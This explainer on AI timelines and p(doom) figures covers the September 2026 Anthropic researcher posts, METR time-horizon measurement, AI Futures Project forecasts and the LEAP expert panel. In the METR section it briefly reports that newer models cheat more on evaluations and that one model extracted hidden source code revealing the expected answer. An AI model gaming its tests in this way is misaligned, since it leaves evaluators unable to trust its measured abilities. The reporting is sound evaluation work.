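# Forecasts of transformative AI within five to ten years and the probability of AI catastrophe: what non-specialists are told and how they can plan

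## What "five to ten years" and "a 10% chance" mean

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) reach the public in two common forms. A timeline gives the date or span of years, often "five to ten years", in which someone expects AI to reach a certain level. A risk figure, known in the field as p(doom), for "probability of doom", gives the percentage chance that AI causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, in the Canadian newspaper L'Express, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, citing the *New York Times*, and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. To compare two forecasts or plan around one, a listener usually has to find out several things the speaker left unsaid.

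### The posts of September 2026

Few people outside the field had heard of p(doom) before September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

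Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years.

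Hubinger soon narrowed his claim. In a follow-up that appears in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. His worry was superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN and put the extinction risk from current models at zero, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The 10% was Hubinger's own number. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Anthropic had not adopted it.

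Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and 169 million views and 164,000 reposts about a week after the resignation (embedded copy in Osterhout, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, 2026). Earlier warnings of the same kind drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly one million (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and partly to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view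 count is not evidence for or against Coxon being right.

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That weakens the charge that he was talking up the company's value to profit from it, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

Hubinger's percentage provoked a sharper argument than the resignation did. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took his post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Axios's own explanation is that people inside an AI laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept from aircraft, drugs and reactors. Almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from those. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of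 safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to make it safe.

The computer scientist Cal Newport heard it that way. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats the posts as an admission by employees of an American company that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably cannot keep it from going off by accident, and that they will carry on. Newport does not believe that current methods lead to superintelligence, but the statement still angered him because he took it as a report about a product.

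Another reason for the gap is that when experts state a percentage about their own subject, listeners assume it comes from a well-understood procedure. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that most of the probabilities ordinary people meet, in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, do come from one. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that the chance of their portfolio going bust is 0.05% and later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

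Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something, rather than a frequency found by counting past cases. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer on the term, makes the same point, saying that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of similar cases. There are no similar cases to count. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making "a wild guess" from gut feeling.

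People in other fields often assign subjective probabilities to one-off events. *How do we make uncertainty usable*, by worldspiritsockpuppet, gives the example of investors, who build the chance of bankruptcy into a company's price even though no one can calculate a bankruptcy rate for a single company. But investors have watched thousands of other companies fail, and they lose money when they judge badly, while nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that no validated model or method supports the figures.

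### Reading a timeline

A timeline is also a set of subjective probabilities spread over dates. To use one, a listener needs to know which event the speaker means, when the count of years starts, and how likely the speaker thinks the event is to happen within the stated span.

Several different events go by similar names. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effects, not by how it works or how intelligent it is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Each forecaster chooses between "most" and "all", and the choice can move a forecast by years, because a system might handle the bulk of office work long before it handles the hardest tenth. AGI could also exist for some time before it transforms the economy and society, if firms are slow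 to adopt it or laws restrict its use. Superintelligence refers to AI that is more capable than AGI.

Coxon's interviews show how easily forecasts of different events can be confused. His original post concerned extinction by the end of the decade. He then told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be "out of control already" by the end of the following year, and told *WIRED* that his colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". International Business Times reported that he had shortened his timeline. But the dates refer to different events (everyone's death, a loss of control, and a period in which companies determine what happens later), so he could believe all three forecasts without having changed his mind.

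The dates meant by "in five to ten years" depend on when the phrase was used, so anyone who comes across it in a quotation needs to know the quotation's date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave that range for AGI in March 2025, which put its arrival between 2030 and 2035. In December 2026, the same words mean 2031 to 2036. A forecaster who still uses them then has pushed the date back by 21 months, perhaps without noticing. One who stands by the original dates should by then be saying "a little over three to a little over eight years".

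Speakers leave out the probability more often than any other part of a forecast. Suppose one person says "five to ten years" and means a 50% chance that AGI arrives in that window, a 25% chance that it comes sooner, and a 25% chance that it comes later or never. Another person uses the same words to mean an 80% chance of arrival in the window, with 10% on either side. The chance of AGI within five years is 25% in the first forecast and 10% in the second, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for early arrival.

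Verbal forecasts are even harder to pin down. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous. They would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This suggests that early arrival is possible and very late arrival unlikely, but it gives no central date, and a reader could reasonably take "uncomfortable ruling out" to mean anything from a few per cent to 20%.

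The central date in a forecast is usually the median. One person's median is the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If her median is 2034, she sees a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year, and she may also see a substantial chance that it arrives by 2029. A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five forecasters answer 2028, 2030, 2034, 2045 and 2070, the median is 2034, although only one of them named that year and the earliest and latest answers are 42 years apart. The average would be about 2041, because the 2070 answer raises it. A news report that gives only "2034" leaves out the spread, which may matter more for planning than the median.

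### Reading a risk figure

To interpret a percentage for AI catastrophe, readers similarly need to know which outcome it refers to, by when, and on what condition. The statements circulating in September 2026 differed on these points. Besides the posts from Anthropic, Axios recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, on what he expects if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Bensinger and colleagues include Hinton's remark that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligence, gave his own summary of the mainstream position in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*.

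| Speaker | Outcome | Chance | Deadline | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on AI developers' beliefs | AI kills everyone | "could" | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Next decade | None |
| Marks, on AI developers' beliefs | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "could" | Next few years | None |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None | None |
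| Christiano | Permanent loss of control; most people could die | "I expect" the loss of control | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | 20 years | None |
| Soares, on AI researchers' views | Extinction | At least 10% | None | "if we rush to build superintelligence" |

The word "doom" can refer to four kinds of outcome. A large harmful event might kill thousands of people or wreck a country's infrastructure, but society recovers. A global catastrophe, as the forecasting surveys define it, is the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population above eight billion, that is over 800 million deaths. Extinction is the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control to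 AI.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's probability for existential catastrophe should be at least as high as her probability for extinction by the same date. Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but neither category includes all of the other. A pandemic that killed a billion people but let the survivors rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" as support for the extinction warning, but such a loss of control need not involve extinction.

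Writers define terms such as p(doom) differently. For Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, p(doom) is the probability of human extinction. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* defines it as the probability of a catastrophe severe enough to threaten human survival, and Scribner notes that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explicitly limits "x-risk", short for existential risk, to extinction by AI. Scribner also prints a chart of expert estimates for a milder outcome, "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030, with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. That 21.5% does not show that the surveyed experts were twice as pessimistic as Hubinger, because his 10% refers to a different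 outcome over a different period.

Some news reports changed the deadlines when they repeated these forecasts. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which, counted from September 2026, means by September 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the same figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the deadline as "this decade", while the article has "within the next decade". The *Hindustan Times* lengthened Coxon's deadline from "by the end of the decade" to the next ten years. L'Express combined the two men's claims and attributed a 10% chance within ten years to Coxon, whose post contained no percentage.

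### From ten years to one

A shorter deadline with the same percentage means a higher risk per year, and a small calculation shows by how much. If the risk is the same every year and r is that yearly risk, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself ten times. A 10% risk over the decade leaves a 90% chance of getting through, so

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.90, and r = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

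A 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years, if it is the same each year, is about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than a tenth of 10% because each year's risk applies only if the earlier years passed without a catastrophe.

The same method converts other estimates to annual rates so that they can be compared. Hinton's 10% over 20 years is about 0.53% a year, half the rate for Hubinger's 10%, which Hubinger gave as "more than" 10%. If Hubinger's 10% applied to the period up to the end of 2030, as in the retelling, the rate would be about 2.4% a year, more than double what he claimed. Gowers says that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. That is 6.9% a year.

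Assuming a constant yearly risk makes forecasts comparable, but few forecasters believe the risk is constant. Hubinger thinks the present risk is low and fears systems that do not yet exist, so on his view the yearly risk starts near zero and rises. The constant yearly figure is therefore not his estimate for 2027. If none of his 10% risk fell in the first three years, the yearly risk over the remaining seven would average about 1.5%.

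### The same 10% from different beliefs

Some risk figures are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing assuming that another happens. Soares' version of the 10% applies only "if we rush to build superintelligence". Hubinger stated no condition, so his number has to account for his expectations about everything that might lower the risk, such as a technical breakthrough, a treaty or a slowdown. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits Hubinger's "more than", and the summary adds "without proper safeguards", which turns his overall estimate into a conditional one.

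The difference can be large. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 10% if companies rush and 2% if they don't, and think a rush is 60% likely. Her overall figure would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8%, so she could truthfully tell one interviewer 10% and another 7%.

When comparing forecasts, the condition that matters most is whether AGI arrives. Leaving aside catastrophes that people might cause with weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the chance that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe by that date if it does. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, reaches 10%. A forecaster who puts those chances at 90% and 11% reaches almost the same figure, 9.9%. Someone close to MIRI's view that superhuman AI built with current methods would almost certainly end in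 disaster could also report 10%, if they thought such AI had only about a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

All of these forecasters would give a journalist the same 10% figure, but they would revise it differently if AGI arrived early in the period. The one who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving would double his estimate of catastrophe to 20%, the one who gave it 90% would barely change his, and the one who expected AGI to bring disaster would go from 10% to near certainty. Hubinger's post does not split his figure into the chance that AGI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does.

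Low figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate is 1%, so in a list of p(doom) values she would look like a sceptic about the danger. Yet she thinks AGI would be just as dangerous as does the forecaster who put the chance of its arrival at 50%, and they disagree only about when it will arrive.

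## The case that transformative AI is less than ten years away

People who expect transformative AI within ten years mostly reason from the automation of AI research. AI systems have become much better at programming. If they keep improving at anything like the present rate, they will take over the coding at AI companies and then the rest of the research. This will speed up progress and produce systems that can do most other cognitive work, which is enough to transform the economy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

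### Dates from the laboratories

Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away at a briefing in Google DeepMind's London offices on 17 March 2025, according to the CNBC article that Longterm Wiki's *AI That Can Match Humans at Any Task Will Be Here* preserves. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* quotes his demanding definition of AGI, "a system that's able to exhibit all the complicated capabilities that humans can". He said reaching it would still take quite a lot of research.

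He gave Axios the same range in December 2025, and by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). At Stanford's business school in 2026, he said around 2030, give or take a year, and called some of his peers "way too certain" about their predictions (The Executive Brief, *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive by 2030*). In October 2026 he gave the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine an estimate of two to three years. By then he had given up daily management of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and chair of DeepMind's board (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026).

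In December 2025, his range ran from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. Ten months later, it ran from October 2028 to October 2029. He brought the early end forward by about two years and the late end by about six, so his forecast is now much more precise as well as earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have put dates on a narrower event, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though OpenAI may think it has a good chance of missing that target. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

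Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction testable, gave the company some credit for making one at all, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. Redwood is a safety research group that takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, so its doubts do not come from a general dismissal of the technology.

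Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than any of these forecasts. At the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, he said that people would look back on "about this time", and perhaps that model, as when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts this claim with the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 99.9% with a software layer that rival developers cannot use and 62.7% with the neutral layer. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Such a score would also not meet Hassabis's definition, which requires the full range of human abilities.

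### What the leaders stand to gain

All these men help run companies that sell AI. Predicting that AGI is near supports a high valuation, helps recruit staff and makes governments listen. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as partly "a positioning statement". Brockman was launching a product, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

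People with an interest in a claim have a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so listeners should learn less from them than from a neutral expert, but cannot conclude that the claim is false. Laboratory leaders also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders do not. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) suggest a way to weigh such testimony. If nobody at the AI companies believed that they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it would not happen by then. Some of them do believe it, so their belief has to count as some evidence that it will. The three forecasters give it little weight, since many other researchers have longer timelines.

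Evidence that outsiders can examine is a better reply to the charge of self-interest than the fact that Hassabis held his view before there was a market for it. He recalls, in McDowell (2026), pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which confused them. But he was seeking their money, so he had a financial interest then too.

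### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used evidence of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

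METR uses a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and checks the runs for cheating. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It also finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%, as a stricter standard.

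METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR first measured GPT-5, its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

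In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the test with 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which changed some of its measurements. In the 32 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew about 91-fold, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every five months.

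METR's own doubling times come from lines fitted through all the leading models, and they depend on where the line starts. A line starting in 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Starting the line in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting it in 2024 gives 89 days. The tasks also affect the result. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from changes to the test.

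Individual measurements are also rough. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. But this fourfold range is only about two doublings, so an error of that size shifts a forecast by months. The forecast depends more on whether the doubling time is three months or seven, which shifts it by years.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added the notice on the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 hours in May 2026 is a reasonable starting point for extrapolation. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would reach that length after about seven doublings. That would happen in September 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in June 2030 if it doubles every seven.

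A 50% success rate is a weak standard for automating work, since an employer would not keep a contractor who failed half the time. At higher success rates, horizons are much shorter. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but it can be roughly estimated from the curve relating success to task length. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, every fivefold cut in length multiplies the odds by four, so odds of 99:1 require tasks about 200 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of less than five minutes.

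People who expect early arrival reply that a stricter standard only delays the result. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and it expects the same at higher rates. If the ratios between the horizons stay fixed, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, and requiring 99% adds 7.7. The table gives the month in which the horizon would reach 2,000 hours at each standard, using the ratios assumed above.

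| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| 4 months | September 2028 | June 2029 | April 2031 |
| 7 months | June 2030 | October 2031 | December 2034 |

All nine dates are less than ten years away. The last column extrapolates the curve far beyond anything METR has measured, so it only illustrates how the reply works.

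Unreliable AI agents can also do valuable work when the results are easy to check, because they can try again after a failure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times longer.

A harder objection to answer is that forecasts extend the trend beyond the task lengths that have been measured reliably. METR's January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Newer models also cheat more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.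 The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. METR also did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, which limits its value as an outside check.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR post from November 2026, says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models reached the limit of what the January test could measure by succeeding at most of it, so the gap in the data is not evidence of a slowdown, but it does not confirm the four-month doubling either. Every date in the table assumes that a trend measured below 16 hours continues up to 2,000 hours.

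### Whether the trend holds outside the test

A longer horizon on METR's tasks leads to transformative AI only if AI makes similar gains on ordinary work. METR gives several reasons for caution. Its human completion times are closest to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

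A year's work is usually made up of many shorter tasks rather than one 2,000-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By its definition, a long task is one like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new fault and a person needs to remember what they have already tried. An AI could automate a job made up of many short tasks well before its horizon reached a year, but another job might contain a few long tasks that hold up the rest of the work.

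Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with weaker data. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach the current software level, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. As with reliability, the gap amounts to a fixed delay only if the growth rate is the same.

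Two writers have compared METR's test with work inside AI companies, and they disagree about how wide the gap is and how fast it is growing. Redwood's author thinks that horizons on typical internal tasks are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that the gap is not growing quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data that OpenAI and Google released later in 2026 that the gap is wide and growing every month. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

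By autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded nearly half the time on the two-to-four-hour tasks, far short of METR's 16 hours, which supports Naam on the size of the gap. But they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the autumn than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that success rate, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in about seven months, at least as fast as METR's slower trend. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they moved on to harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

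### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts on the early side. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is well short of transformative AI. It matters to the forecasters because they expect it to speed up everything that follows. Their median dates for it moved earlier through the year:

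| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Much of the change in April came from METR's results. Kokotajlo and Lifland had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, and after seeing the January results and several new models they cut it to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In a plain extrapolation at four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

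The forecasters also differ greatly in confidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's August range, from his 10% date to his 90% date, runs from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070. Both assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a treaty or a voluntary pause would make the forecasts inapplicable without proving them wrong.

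By August the forecasters had grown unhappy with relying on METR's chart, because they could not say what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. He assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

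The starting figure is very uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method made this too low. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives a wait of about 45 months, until the spring of 2030. The forecasters also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging, though the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

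Their view changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

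The main cause was METR's report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The forecasters published in a hurry and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the conclusion. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. That miss was a good reason to revise the model, but the revision also shows how far a single report can move the forecast dates.

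Others who accept that progress has sped up agree only in part. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nobody had tried to slow down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether automated AI research would lead to AI that matches top experts at everything. METR's report covers only how fast AI is automating AI research, not this next step. People with longer timelines mostly doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman in other fields, because those fields need data that AI companies cannot collect in-house.

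## The case for later dates and for wide ranges

Many people who follow AI closely do not expect it to transform the economy and society within ten years. Some think AI systems still lack abilities that will take decades to develop. Others think the abilities may come soon but firms and governments will need decades to put them to use. A more modest position is that nobody has enough evidence to choose between an early date and a late one, so everyone should prepare for both.

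### The expert panel and the year 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed experts about AI every month since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. The four kinds of expert gave much the same answers, which is evidence against the common idea that economists doubt AI progress and people in the industry believe in it.

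In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when the technology itself would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Because the definition requires this in every such occupation, a shortfall in just one could delay the date for years after AI had taken over most office work. A footnote in the same post gives a different threshold, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

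The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

A headline such as "experts say 2050" leaves out the assumption. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and so would think that AGI probably won't arrive by then. The same calculation works for the other dates.

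| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so her median would be about 2057. The calculation treats a group's medians as one person's beliefs, and perhaps no panellist holds exactly this combination. The headline also leaves out the early part of the range, and someone who sees a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 has not ruled out early arrival.

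In another question, closer to transformative AI, LEAP asked experts how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Murphy and colleagues also put the Industrial Revolution at level 9. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. Together, these make a 35% chance by 2040 of an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Both answers can be right, because AI could transform the economy even if it still could not take over a few occupations, so 2050 is not the panel's date for transformative AI.

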